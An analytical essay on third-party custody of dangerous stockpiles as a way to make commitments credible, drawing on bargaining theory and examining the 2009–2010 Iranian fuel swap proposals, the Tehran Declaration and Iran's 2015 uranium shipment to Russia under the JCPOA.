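# Third-party custody of dangerous materials as assurance: Iran's uranium, Syria's chemical weapons, fuel banks and proposals for AI

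## How handing a stockpile to an outside holder can reassure a rival

In third-party custody, a state hands physical control of a dangerous stockpile to an outside holder, usually another state or an international body, so that a rival has less to fear from the stockpile. The state that gives up control is the depositor, and whoever holds the stockpile or controls access to it is the custodian. Governments have arranged custody, or tried to, for Iran's enriched uranium and Syria's chemical weapons. In North Korea and Nepal, outside monitors sealed stockpiles without removing them from the country. Fuel banks are instead meant to give states less reason to build their own fuel plants. An outside body keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for states that lose their normal supply for political reasons. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have proposed outside control of model weights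 (the numbers, learned in training, that make an AI model work) and of the specialised chips that run them.

Two international bodies do much of the checking in the nuclear and chemical cases. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, inspects nuclear material to check whether states are using it only for peaceful purposes. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, verifies compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires member states to declare and destroy their chemical weapons. Neither body can force a state to comply. Their inspectors can count and seal materials and report what they find, but governments decide how to respond to an unfavorable report.

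### Why a promise about a stockpile is hard to believe

When a state keeps a stockpile at home and promises not to use it, even sincerely, its rival has to guess whether the state will keep its promise once that no longer serves its interests. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated this as a commitment problem. A bargain that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority can enforce it. Better information does not solve the problem, which arises in Fearon's model even though the two states fully understand each other's motives and would like to avoid the costs of fighting.

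The model runs over many periods. In each one, state A makes a demand and state B either accepts it or goes to war. A would win a war with probability p₁ today and with a higher probability, p₂, from the next period on. Once A is stronger it will demand more, and B knows this. A can offer B everything in dispute today, but it has no way to bind itself tomorrow. B therefore does better to attack at once whenever

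δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the states give to the next period relative to the present one, and c is B's cost of fighting. Roughly, B attacks if it expects to lose a lot of ground and war is cheap by comparison. It need not expect A to attack later. The peace it would have to accept from a stronger A is reason enough.

A growing stock of bomb material is a clear example of an expected jump in a state's chance of winning a war, from p₁ to p₂. Fearon briefly mentions a way out. The rising state can gain by transferring away or otherwise limiting the source of its new strength, because it may then avoid being attacked. Fearon compares this to "compensation" in the old European balance of power, when a state that had gained territory was supposed to let its rivals gain some too. Custody is milder, since the depositor may keep ownership and perhaps one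 day get the material back.

The economist Schelling (1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that enforcing a promise requires an authority that can punish violations and a way to detect them. Hostile states seldom have such an authority, and they can detect violations only some of the time. In ordinary trade, repeated dealing discourages cheating because a cheat loses future business, but Fearon points out that this doesn't work when a single betrayal could destroy the victim.

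Schelling's earlier article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), contains two remedies that apply to stockpiles. One is to change what is promised. For example, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island itself useless. The other is to tie the bargain to something visible when what matters is hidden, as a briber who cannot watch a secret ballot pays only if the election is won. Inspectors cannot observe a government's intentions, so a bargain over a stockpile can depend instead on canisters that they can count, weigh and watch leave port.

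Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can make a promise credible. They can tie their hands, by creating a domestic audience that will punish them if they back out, or they can sink costs, by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Custody does some of both. A government that has publicly shipped its stockpile away will find it awkward to demand it back, and it has given up material that cost money to make. But a desperate government, or a new one, may decide that the awkwardness is worth it. Even a leader who no longer cares about the promise still has to recover the material or make more. How much this reassures a rival depends on how long that would take.

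### The stockpile as a hostage

Rulers once exchanged hostages to make agreements hold. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to commercial contracts, first in *Credible Commitments* (1983) and then in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). In the basic case, a supplier can produce cheaply only by buying equipment that it can't use for any other customer. The supplier would bear the loss if the buyer cancelled, so the buyer posts something of value as a hostage, which the supplier keeps if that happens. When the hostage is worth as much as the equipment, and worth the same to both of them, the buyer cancels only if the product would sell for less than the remaining cost of making it. The supplier can then afford to charge a lower price, which is why the buyer offers the hostage willingly.

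The sociologist Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, reduced the matter to one inequality. One party decides whether to trust, and the other then decides whether to honour the trust or abuse it. Let R be what the second party gets by honouring it, T the larger amount it gets by abusing it, and K the value it puts on a hostage that it loses if, and only if, it cheats. Honesty pays when

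K > T − R

that is, when the hostage is worth more to its giver than the gain from cheating.

A stockpile in outside custody is partly a hostage, because the depositor values it, as fuel or as a bargaining chip, and stands to lose it by cheating. Unlike a traditional hostage, such as a king's daughter, the stockpile is also the means of cheating, so a rival gains something from its removal even if the depositor has stopped caring about it. A deposit of gold might bind a government quite tightly, but it would leave the government's weapons where they were.

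Raub's "if, and only if" is a strong assumption because the custodian may misuse the material, lose it or refuse to return it even when the depositor has kept its word. Suppose this happens with probability q. An honest depositor then loses qK on average, so cheating adds an expected loss of only (1 − q)K, and the condition tightens to (1 − q)K > T − R. An unreliable custodian therefore makes states reluctant to deposit anything and leaves those that do with less to lose by cheating.

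Williamson worried that a holder might contrive a breach or use a technicality to keep the hostage. His remedy is to give a hostage the holder has little reason to keep, so a king who loves two daughters equally should send the ugly one. For uranium, this suggests choosing a custodian that already has plenty. But a hostage that is worthless to its holder does not compensate the holder if the giver cheats, and Williamson recommends it only where the hostage is meant to sort reliable partners from unreliable ones. Schelling also pointed out that outsiders cannot know what a hostage is worth to the giver, who in this example may secretly dislike his daughter.

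The rival also has reason to worry that the custodian will return the material too early. Schelling gives the example of a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will never pay more than $16,000. The bet seems to cap his price, until the seller finds the third party and pays a small sum to have it called off. Such a commitment mostly means the seller bargains with the third party instead. Custody has the same weakness if the depositor can bribe or pressure the custodian.

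### Five arrangements

Sealing in place leaves the stockpile where it is, under locks, tags or cameras that an outside party controls. It is quick and cheap, and a proud government can accept it without sending its property abroad. Sealing can alert the rival to tampering but does little to prevent it, since the depositor can break a seal in minutes.

A depositor that sends its stockpile abroad with a right of return puts a border and a custodian between itself and the material. It can keep legal ownership (title), and a return clause sets out when it may take the stockpile back. The arrangement is an escrow if the custodian must release or return the material once agreed conditions are met. How well the escrow works depends almost entirely on how the parties word those conditions and who judges whether they have been met.

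In an exchange, the depositor permanently gives up the material and receives something less dangerous that it can still use. In 2015, for example, Iran sent enriched uranium to Russia and received natural uranium in return. Once the swap is complete, the depositor has nothing to reclaim, which removes most of the risk of relying on a custodian. Until then, the two sides can disagree over who delivers first.

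Removal for destruction, which Syria accepted for its chemical weapons in 2013, gives the firmest assurance about whatever leaves, because none of it can be returned. But the assurance does not cover anything the depositor omits from its declared list of holdings, and Syria's list turned out to have gaps.

In a fuel bank, the promise runs the other way: the custodian commits to keeping fuel in reserve for states that forgo their own fuel plants. No dangerous stockpile changes hands, but those states run the risk that the custodian will refuse to deliver when they need the fuel.

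### Five questions for every case

These arrangements differ in so many details that it helps to put the same questions to each of them:

1. Who holds the stockpile? A custodian close to the depositor may release it too readily, and one close to the rival may never let it go.
2. Who owns it? If title stays with the depositor, a refusal to return the material is a seizure. If title has passed, the depositor can only ask.
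3. Can it come back, and on whose decision?
4. What residual capacity remains? This covers everything the depositor can still use or rebuild afterwards, including hidden stock, equipment and know-how.
5. What does the depositor receive, and does it arrive before the material leaves or after?

### The two-sided test

A custody arrangement has to satisfy both the rival and the depositor. The rival must have time to notice and respond before the depositor could recover or rebuild the stockpile. If the other side defaults after the handover, the depositor must be no worse off than it was before.

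Fearon's discussion of strategic territory helps explain why depositors are so wary of giving up a stockpile. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad, largely because the Finns feared he would use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. Handing over a stockpile can carry a similar risk. The depositor loses bargaining power as well as the price of the material, and the other side may then raise its demands.

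An invented case shows how the two halves interact. A state has 100 units of material, and a weapon takes 50. Its plant makes 10 units a month, and turning finished material into a weapon takes one more month. Inspectors would notice secret production within a month, and the rival would then need three months to respond, so the rival needs the state to be more than four months from a weapon when production starts. If the rival is alerted immediately, because a camera records a broken seal or the depositor openly asks for its material back, it needs more than three months.

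| What the depositor does | Months to a weapon | Rival needs more than | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals all 100 units at home | 1 | 3 | No |
| Ships all 100 abroad, returnable on one month's notice | 2 | 3 | No |
| Ships 80 for good, keeps 20 | 4 | 4 | No, by a hair |
| Ships all 100 for good | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Ships all 100 for good, but has 30 more hidden | 3 | 4 | No, though the rival believes it is |
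| Ships 80 for good, keeps 20, halves the plant's output | 7 | 4 | Yes |

Comparing the last row with the fourth shows that cutting the plant's output adds more time than shipping out the last 20 units. A rival that looks only at how much material is shipped out may therefore bargain for the less useful concession.

Suppose a depositor values its stockpile at 100, and its rival offers sanctions relief worth 150 once all the material has gone. If the rival then defaults, the depositor loses 100. Requiring the custodian to return the material after a default would help, but only as far as the depositor trusts the custodian. If the depositor sees an 80 percent chance of getting the material back, its expected loss from a default is 20, which an advance payment of 20 would cover on average. But in the one case in five where the custodian keeps the material, the depositor would still be down by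 80, and few governments would consider that a fair gamble.

Schelling suggested cutting a large exchange into small ones, so that neither side ever risks much on the other's good faith. Here the rival could pay 20 in advance and then 26 after each of five shipments of 20 units. The depositor would never have given up more than it had been paid for, and it would not need to trust the custodian.

The rival fares less well under this schedule. After two shipments the depositor still has 60 units, enough for a weapon in a month. After four it has 20 left and is exactly four months away, which is not quite long enough for the rival, who has by then paid 124 of the 150. The rival gains almost all of its security from the last shipment. In a note on strategic territory, Fearon remarks that this kind of bargaining breaks down only when the smallest possible transfer greatly shifts the military balance,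 and that states can avoid war if they can trade in small enough amounts. Weapons material can be divided as finely as anyone likes, but a bomb requires a minimum quantity, so the order of shipments and payments can matter as much to the two sides as the total.

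## The failed Iranian fuel swaps of 2009 and 2010

In 2009 and again in 2010, Iran agreed to exchange part of its enriched uranium for reactor fuel, and both deals collapsed. The negotiators argued mostly about who should deliver first and had little trouble agreeing on what to exchange. Iran kept enriching during the dispute, so an offer of the same amount of uranium was worth less to the other side every month.

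The fuel was for the Tehran Research Reactor, a small reactor that the United States supplied in 1967 and Iran uses mainly to make medical radioisotopes. It originally ran on weapons-grade uranium. Argentina converted it to use fuel enriched to 19.75 percent, usually rounded to 20, and supplied the fuel it had run on since 1993. In June 2009, with perhaps 12 to 18 months of fuel left, Iran asked the IAEA to help it find a new supplier.

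Only Argentina and France made such fuel, and neither was keen to sell it to Iran. Fitzpatrick (2011), in *Containing the Iranian Nuclear Crisis*, thinks it very likely that Iran expected a refusal and wanted an excuse to enrich to 20 percent itself. *The Deal That Got Away*, by Poneman and Nowrouzzadeh, reports that Gary Samore, who coordinated arms control policy at the White House, suspected the same. Poneman led the American delegation in the talks that followed, so the account is first-hand but written from the American side. Such an excuse would have been valuable. By Fitzpatrick's figures, enriching uranium to 3.5 percent takes 72 percent of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 20 percent takes 90 percent. Imported fuel is much less of a worry because it arrives as finished assemblies. Iran would have to take them apart and turn the uranium back into gas before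 enriching it further.

### The October 2009 plan

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested supplying the fuel and so removing the excuse. American and Russian officials added the idea that Iran should pay in uranium. Iran accepted the principle in Geneva on 1 October, and three days of talks in Vienna later that month produced a draft. The other parties to it were France, Russia, the United States and the IAEA, together known as the Vienna Group. The plan ran as follows:

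1. Iran would ship out about 1,200 kg of LEU, enriched to roughly 3.5 percent, in a single batch. France insisted on a deadline of the end of 2009.
2. The IAEA would take custody of the uranium as it left Iran and pass it to Russia.
3. Russia would enrich it to 19.75 percent, which would yield about 120 kg.
4. France would make that material into fuel assemblies.
5. The IAEA would deliver the fuel to Tehran, beginning about a year after the shipment. The full amount would run the reactor for ten to fifteen years.

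The year's wait was largely for technical reasons. Each research reactor needs fuel of its own design, so the French manufacturer kept none in stock and needed about a year to make it. The fuel could not have been delivered on the day Iran's uranium left.

Fitzpatrick estimates that Iran needed roughly 1,200 kg of LEU, the amount to be shipped out, to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Acton (2010), in *Progress or Setback*, puts the figure nearer 1,000 kg. Iran had about 1,600 kg in October 2009, so the shipment would have left it with 400 kg, too little for a weapon. American officials hoped to negotiate a wider settlement in the time Iran would need to rebuild its stockpile. Iran would get its fuel and, because the deal did not require it to stop enriching, could present the deal as acceptance of its enrichment programme.

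Iran, though, would give up its main bargaining asset a year before it received any fuel, and it had a grievance against France over an earlier fuel deal. Under the Shah it had lent $1 billion to help build the plant of Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, in exchange for access to fuel. After the 1979 revolution Iran halted its payments and demanded the loan back. When it later asked for fuel, it was under Western sanctions and France refused, as the Arms Control Association's *Iranian Response to LEU Fuel Deal Unclear* recounts. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, raised this history at the first session in Vienna.

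The others responded by adding guarantors. ElBaradei offered IAEA custody and a promise that the agency would find fuel if the suppliers defaulted. Russia offered to sign the contract itself and hire France as a subcontractor, and the United States offered a statement of support and help with the reactor's safety. By ElBaradei's account, Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, was ready to ship all 1,200 kg at once if the United States replaced France and Russia as Iran's counterpart, but Poneman's instructions did not allow it. Whoever signed the contract, a French factory, or just possibly an Argentine one, would still have to make the fuel. And once Russia had enriched the uranium further, Iran could not get it back in its original form.

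France, Russia and the United States accepted the draft by the deadline of 23 October, but Iran did not. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad favoured it, but he had just come through a disputed election, and rivals across the political spectrum attacked the deal. Ali Larijani, the speaker of parliament, called it a pretext for taking Iran's uranium. Samore blames the collapse entirely on domestic politics. Puneet Talwar, another American negotiator, gives more weight to distrust of the West and to Tehran's inflated idea of the uranium's value. The two explanations are compatible, since rivals who wanted to deny Ahmadinejad a success could point to a real weakness in the terms.

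A default would have done Iran little material harm, since it was producing about 120 kg a month and could have replaced the whole shipment in ten months. Iran was probably more afraid of losing leverage. *Iran Rejects the Uranium Deal*, an analysis from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, suggested that Iran expected to be more exposed to American pressure once the uranium had gone. The Finns had a similar fear about giving up their islands in 1939. Mohsen Rezai, a conservative politician, wanted to keep 1,100 kg at home to bargain with. Fitzpatrick finds that amount suspiciously close to what is needed for a bomb.

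### Iran's counter-offers

Soltanieh had already asked in Vienna for the uranium to leave in small batches and be exchanged simultaneously for fuel. On 29 October, Iran gave the IAEA an alternative plan, though it had still not formally answered the Vienna draft. According to BASIC's *Iran update number 138* (2009), Iran seems to have offered either to ship the uranium in batches only after the fuel arrived or to swap the two simultaneously on Iranian soil. Salehi later told ElBaradei that the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would accept only batches of 400 kg, each leaving as Iran received fuel. In February 2010, Ahmadinejad said on television that Iran could wait four or five months for fuel after shipping its uranium, but the official transcript omitted the remark.

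Under the simultaneous exchange Iran wanted, no uranium would have left the country until France had finished the fuel. By then, a year later, Iran would have made another 1,440 kg. Its stock would have climbed from 1,600 kg to about 3,040 kg, then dropped to 1,840 kg at the swap, without ever falling below 1,600 kg. The Vienna plan would also have left Iran with 1,840 kg after a year, but the stock would have fallen to 400 kg at once. It would then have stayed below the amount needed for a bomb for five to seven months, depending on whether a bomb takes 1,000 kg or 1,200 kg. The United States and its partners wanted the deal mainly for those months.

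Splitting the swap into batches did not help. Dividing a large exchange into small ones, as Schelling advised, protects both sides when each part is worth something by itself, but removing 400 kg of uranium from a stock of 3,000 kg would hardly have delayed a bomb.

In March 2010 Iran offered to put the 1,200 kg under IAEA seal on Kish Island, in Iranian territory, until the fuel arrived. Fitzpatrick objects that Iran could still have seized the material. Iran had already made the IAEA break seals on nuclear equipment, Fitzpatrick recalls, when it abandoned its 2003 and 2004 suspension agreements with three European governments.

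A better compromise had been on offer since November 2009. Iran would ship its uranium to Turkey, which would hold it in escrow while France made the fuel, and Iran would get it back if the fuel did not come. In GPS Daily's *Nuclear fuel swap inside Iran not an option*, ElBaradei described Turkey as a country that all the parties trusted. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) pointed out that escrow and a simultaneous swap could be combined if the uranium stayed in Turkey until the fuel arrived. Iran did not accept the offer. On 9 February 2010 it began enriching uranium to 20 percent, although it could not yet make reactor fuel from the product.

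### The Tehran Declaration

On 17 May 2010 Iran accepted an arrangement very similar to the Turkish escrow. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and Turkey's prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, had gone to Tehran to broker it, and the three countries' foreign ministers signed the ten-paragraph *Joint Declaration of the Ministers of Foreign Affairs* (Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2010).

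The first four paragraphs are mostly preamble, but in them the ministers affirmed Iran's right to a nuclear fuel cycle that includes enrichment, which the Security Council had demanded that Iran suspend. They also wrote that the exchange should lead states to avoid measures, and even "rhetorical statements", that would jeopardise Iran's rights under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Under paragraph 5, Iran would deposit 1,200 kg of LEU in Turkey. The uranium would remain Iran's property, and both Iran and the IAEA could station observers there. The October plan would have turned this uranium, or an equivalent amount, into the fuel. Under the new plan, it would stay in Turkey as security while the Vienna Group made the fuel from someone else's uranium. This suited Iran because an untouched deposit could be returned. Acton noticed that it was unclear whether the 1,200 kg referred to uranium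 alone or to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process, which is about a third fluorine by weight.

The Vienna Group objected to Iran keeping ownership of the uranium, because the IAEA's proposal would have given the agency "custody" throughout. In MR Online's *A Lesson in Bad Faith*, the translator Tomás Rosa Bueno answered that custody does not exclude ownership. He is right, and Iran's ownership alone would have done the other side little harm. The timetable and the return clause were more serious problems.

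Under paragraphs 6 and 7, Iran would notify the IAEA in writing within seven days and then negotiate a detailed agreement with the Vienna Group. Under that agreement, Iran was ready to deposit its uranium within one month, and the Vienna Group was to deliver all 120 kg of fuel within one year. But the ministers set no deadline for concluding the agreement, and therefore none for the uranium to leave Iran. A year was also too short for the fuel. The IAEA's October draft had promised only the first part of it in about a year, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fuel Swaps Compared* (2010) reports that the French manufacturer wanted at least two years for the full amount. Bueno asked why the great powers could not produce 120 kg in twelve months when Iran had enriched 22 kg in six, but making the fuel assemblies took longer than enriching the uranium.

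Under paragraph 8, if the declaration's provisions "are not respected", Turkey, at Iran's request, "will return swiftly and unconditionally Iran's LEU to Iran". The November escrow offer would have let Iran reclaim its uranium only if the fuel failed to arrive, which anyone could check. In Tehran the ministers extended this right to a breach of any provision and named nobody to decide whether a breach had occurred. Read literally, the clause might have allowed Iran to cite the preamble and recall its uranium over new sanctions or even a hostile speech. Even without such a dispute, Iran would probably have gained the right to recall it after a year, because part of the fuel was almost certain to be late.

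The declaration still comes closer to a true escrow than any other custody case, with a neutral holder, a deposit kept intact and a stated condition for returning it. But an escrow also needs a rule for what happens to the deposit when all parties meet their obligations, and the ministers did not say who would get the 1,200 kg of uranium once Iran had its fuel. Bueno thought it obvious that the uranium would go to whoever supplied the fuel. A detailed agreement could have confirmed that and narrowed the return clause.

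### The same 1,200 kg, seven months later

The quantity was a harder problem, because Iran had kept enriching uranium since October and the same shipment would have removed a shrinking share of its stockpile.

| Date | Iran's LEU | Share removed by 1,200 kg | Left in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | about 1,600 kg | 75% | 400 kg |
| 1 May 2010 | 2,427 kg | 49% | 1,227 kg |
| Mid-November 2010 | about 3,200 kg | 38% | 2,000 kg |

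The May figure comes from the IAEA, as Crail reports in *Iranian Fuel Swap Still Up for Discussion*. Estimates for October 2009 range from 1,500 to 1,700 kg. The lowest estimate gives the share of nearly 80 percent that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites.

A little algebra shows how fast the value drained away. Let S be the stock in October 2009, Q the quantity shipped, r the monthly output and B the amount needed for a bomb. After a shipment, Iran is back to a bomb's worth when the number of months since October 2009 reaches

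(B + Q − S) / r

With S at 1,600 kg, Q at 1,200 kg, r at 120 kg and B between 1,000 and 1,200 kg, the formula gives five to seven months, or some time between March and May 2010. The formula does not include the shipment date, so shipping late does not postpone the day when Iran again has enough for a bomb, and each month of delay takes a month off the time gained by shipping. By 17 May that time had more or less run out.

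The comparison between 75 and 49 percent is therefore a little unfair to Brazil and Turkey. If Iran had shipped its uranium in October, it would still have had about 1,200 kg at home by May. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) made this point later in 2010 in *New Fuel Deal with Iran*, and added that removing 1,200 kg at any time takes away the material for one potential bomb. That benefit is real but smaller than what the Vienna plan offered, because the United States had wanted a period in which Iran could not make a bomb at all.

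The parties would have had to raise the shipment to about 2,000 kg to leave Iran with only 400 kg in May. Washington decided on 2,000 kg later in the year, according to a *New York Times* report cited in FAS's *Iran Fuel Negotiations*, but by then Iran had about 3,100 kg and would have kept 1,100. Fitzpatrick proposed exporting uranium continually to keep the stock in Iran below one weapon's worth, a limit that would not lose its value as production continued.

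The declaration also did not mention 20 percent enrichment, which Iran had not begun when the Vienna Group made its offer. FAS estimated that a stockpile enriched to that level would cut Iran's time to a bomb by more than half.

The deals failed the two-sided test in opposite ways. The Vienna plan would have given Iran's rivals some months of safety but left Iran with little protection against a default. The Tehran deal gave Iran nearly all the protection a depositor could want. Iran would also have kept a bomb's worth of LEU at home, which is one reason the bargain had become easier to accept. This met Rezai's demand of the previous autumn without anyone having to argue for it.

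### Why the second deal died

Soon after the signing, on 18 May, the five permanent members of the Security Council sent a draft sanctions resolution to the other ten. Iran confirmed its acceptance to the IAEA on 24 May, the last day allowed. On 7 June the agency's new head said he was still awaiting replies from France, Russia and the United States (Amano 2010, *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*). The three replies arrived on 9 June with an identical list of nine concerns. A few hours later the Council adopted the sanctions by 12 votes to 2, with Brazil and Turkey voting against and Lebanon abstaining.

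American officials objected that Iran's stock had grown, that Iran was enriching to 20 percent, and that it had signed only to escape sanctions. The first two points were true, but they had also been true on 20 April, when President Barack Obama wrote to Lula about the terms of a swap. Iran then had well over 2,000 kg of LEU and had been enriching to 20 percent for ten weeks. *President Obama Should Be Honest About the Iran-Turkey-Brazil Nuclear Deal* (Leverett and Leverett, 2010) prints long extracts from the letter, in which Obama wrote that shipping out 1,200 kg would reduce the stockpile substantially and urged Brazil to press Iran to accept the Turkish escrow. According to Leverett and Leverett, he set no condition about 20 percent enrichment. An American official later explained that the letter "was not intended to lay out a comprehensive position" (Crail, *Brazil, Turkey Broker Fuel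 Swap With Iran*). Even so, it is odd to leave out a condition that would lead the United States to reject the deal.

The charge about sanctions has better support. Fitzpatrick notes that Iran dropped its demand for a simultaneous exchange only after Russia and China had backed the draft sanctions resolution. Still, a government that threatens sanctions to win concessions can hardly dismiss a concession because the threat produced it. Washington probably objected mainly because it had spent months assembling the votes and did not want to risk them for a text that set no date for the uranium to leave Iran.

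Brazil's foreign minister, Celso Amorim, insisted that the mediators had followed the existing American terms. They had done so on the quantity, the place and the order of delivery, but the return clause was much wider than the one Obama described, and Obama had also told Lula in the letter that he would pursue sanctions in the meantime. Amorim complained that nobody had warned Brazil about 20 percent enrichment. American officials replied that they had raised it, and that Brazil's own UN ambassador had asked Iran's foreign minister about it on 7 May. If so, Brazil knew ten days before the signing that the question was open. It also had some reason for hope, because Salehi had promised in February that Iran would stop enriching to that level if the West supplied fuel. On 17 May, however, Salehi told Reuters that the swap and the enrichment were unrelated. This surprised Brazilian officials,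 according to Diehl, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Lula has not given up on the agreement. The Tribune reported in 2026 that he had given a copy to President Donald Trump, and that he suspected the great powers had slighted it because "Third World" countries had negotiated it.

Turkey's ambassador complained about the timing, telling the UN Security Council's *6335th meeting* (2010) that receiving a negative reply on the day of the vote had "a determining effect" on Turkey's position. The dates support his complaint. The Vienna Group took sixteen days to answer Iran's letter and left no time for a response, and the draft resolution had been circulating since before the letter arrived. But the timing does not explain why the answer was negative, and the ambassador himself called on Iran in the same speech to dispel concerns about its 20 percent uranium.

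The Iranian account, that sanctions wrecked a deal Iran had accepted in good faith, fits the events from 17 May onwards but leaves out the previous six months. When the United States first offered the Turkish escrow, Iran had about 1,800 kg of LEU and was not yet enriching to 20 percent, so the two most serious objections of June 2010 would have been much weaker or would not have applied. Even on the day of the sanctions vote, the US ambassador to the IAEA said that a swap that met the Vienna Group's concerns would still be a positive step. In late June, Ahmadinejad announced that Iran would hold no talks before late August, as "punishment" for the resolution. Talks resumed that December, but Iran was unwilling to discuss its nuclear programme. In August 2011, with Iran's stock at about 4,500 kg, its new nuclear chief, Fereydoun Abbasi, said the country was no longer interested in a fuel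 swap of any kind. Iran did not ship out the bulk of its enriched uranium until its exchange with Russia in 2015.

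## Iran's shipment of enriched uranium to Russia in 2015

On 28 December 2015 a ship left Iran for Russia with about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium, almost all that Iran had. The swaps proposed in 2009 and 2010 would have removed 1,200 kg, but Iran had kept enriching since then. The Congressional Research Service (2016) estimates that by January 2014 Iran had produced enough uranium enriched to up to 5 percent for as many as eight weapons, if it were enriched further. The shipment was part of a deal in which Iran also cut back its enrichment plants and the other side lifted sanctions.

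### The terms

On 14 July 2015 Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) concluded the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), or JCPOA. For 15 years Iran would hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, or the equivalent in other chemical forms, and would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent. The 300 kg cap was about a quarter of the roughly 1,200 kg of such material needed for a bomb. Fitzpatrick had proposed a standing limit of this kind.

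Iran could dilute the surplus to the level of natural uranium, or sell it abroad and take natural uranium in return. It could turn its uranium oxide enriched to between 5 and 20 percent into fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor, sell it abroad or dilute it to 3.67 percent or less. Salehi, Iran's nuclear chief, said that turning the surplus into fuel would take two or three years and that diluting it would be irrational after the effort of enriching it. Nuclear Engineering International reports that he thought an exchange or sale "more reasonable and easier".

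The parties exempted some material from the 300 kg limit, including finished fuel from Russia and, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, uranium in waste and laboratory contamination. Critics emphasized these exemptions. The best-documented one, for uranium stuck in the pipework of a powder plant, covered roughly 20 to 40 kg, which would hardly affect the time Iran would need to make a bomb.

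The terms on centrifuges mattered more. For ten years, Iran would enrich with no more than 5,060 machines at Natanz, all of them IR-1s, its oldest and weakest model. Another 1,044 could stay at Fordow, an underground site, but could not enrich uranium. Iran would remove the rest, including its more powerful IR-2m machines, and store them in another hall at Natanz under seal and constant IAEA monitoring. The six powers settled for this rather than requiring Iran to destroy the machines or to send them abroad like the uranium.

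The parties agreed no terms for returning the uranium that Iran sold, so Iran could not ask for it back if sanctions were reimposed. Iran had stated on record, however, that it would treat reimposed sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". Its protection against a default by the other parties was therefore the enrichment plant it had kept, which it could use to make more enriched uranium.

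### The exchange

Stephen Mull (2015), who coordinated the agreement's implementation at the State Department, told the Senate on 17 December that Iran had commercial contracts to ship its enriched uranium to Russia and would dilute the rest. Title to most of the material therefore passed to Russia, which acted more as a buyer than a custodian and could use or resell the material as it liked.

The order of delivery, which had wrecked the earlier swaps, caused little trouble this time because Russia and Kazakhstan had natural uranium on hand, whereas reactor fuel has to be made to order. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman of Iran's nuclear agency, said that the last batch, 60 tonnes from Kazakhstan, arrived on 28 December, after Iran had already received uranium from Russia. The Security Council's ban on such imports was still in force, as an Iranian official pointed out at the time, so the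 six powers were letting Iran receive its side of the exchange before they lifted the sanctions.

Norway paid for the Kazakh batch. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway assists in the implementation of the agreement on Iran's nuclear programme* (2015) puts the cost at around $6 million, including transport, and adds that Norwegian radiation experts checked the consignment on 27 December. The sum was fairly small and Norway had no stake in the dispute, but its payment helped to close the deal. Nobody had arranged for an outsider to pay in 2009.

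The American and Iranian governments agreed that about 11 tonnes of material left Iran. American officials gave the weight as 25,000 pounds (11.3 tonnes). The Express Tribune's *Iran ships uranium to Russia under nuclear deal* (2015) quoted an Iranian news agency as saying that 8.5 tonnes had left and around 140 tonnes of natural uranium had arrived. A day later, Iran's nuclear agency said that 11 tonnes had left and about 200 had arrived, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran says days away from nuclear deal implementation* (2015). The 140 tonnes from Russia and 60 from Kazakhstan account for the higher incoming figure.

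The difference between the outgoing figures has two plausible explanations. The State Department described its 25,000 pounds (about 11.3 tonnes) as a mixture of uranium enriched to 5 and 20 percent, scrap and unfinished fuel plates. The 8.5 tonnes may cover only the main sale to Russia, which Salehi had announced on 19 December as nine tonnes in exchange for roughly 140 tonnes, according to Fox News' *Iran to ship nine tons of enriched uranium to Russia* (2015). Or the 8.5 tonnes may be the weight of the uranium alone. Uranium would then make up 75 percent of the cargo, a believable share for a mixture of hexafluoride (68 percent uranium) and oxides (85 to 88 percent). Neither government published an itemised list.

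IAEA inspectors verified the loading. The Barents Observer's *Here comes Iran's low-enriched uranium* describes how the ship, the *Mikhail Dudin*, then sailed round Denmark towards St Petersburg. Outside checks stopped after that. At a February 2016 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Iran Nuclear Deal Oversight* (2016), Representative Chris Smith pressed Mull on where the uranium was. Mull conceded that the United States could not go and look, and that as far as he knew Russia had not yet decided where to keep it. He said the important question was whether the uranium would go back to Iran, and guaranteed that the United States would know if any of it did, but Smith still called the arrangement a flaw.

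Mull's argument was more convincing, at least with Russia as the custodian. Russia already had a vast stock of enriched uranium and gained no weapons capability from Iran's. The remaining danger was that Russia would secretly send the material back, which inspectors in Iran could watch for. But this reasoning only works for a declared programme, because a secret return to a secret plant would have been harder to detect, though Russia had no obvious reason to attempt one.

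On 16 January 2016, the IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirmed that Iran had completed the other steps and that its stock was at or below 300 kg. The United States, the European Union and the Security Council lifted their nuclear-related sanctions the same day. Mull estimated that Iran regained access to slightly more than $100 billion in frozen assets, about half of which it had already committed to debts and stalled trade deals.

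### A small escrow inside the sale

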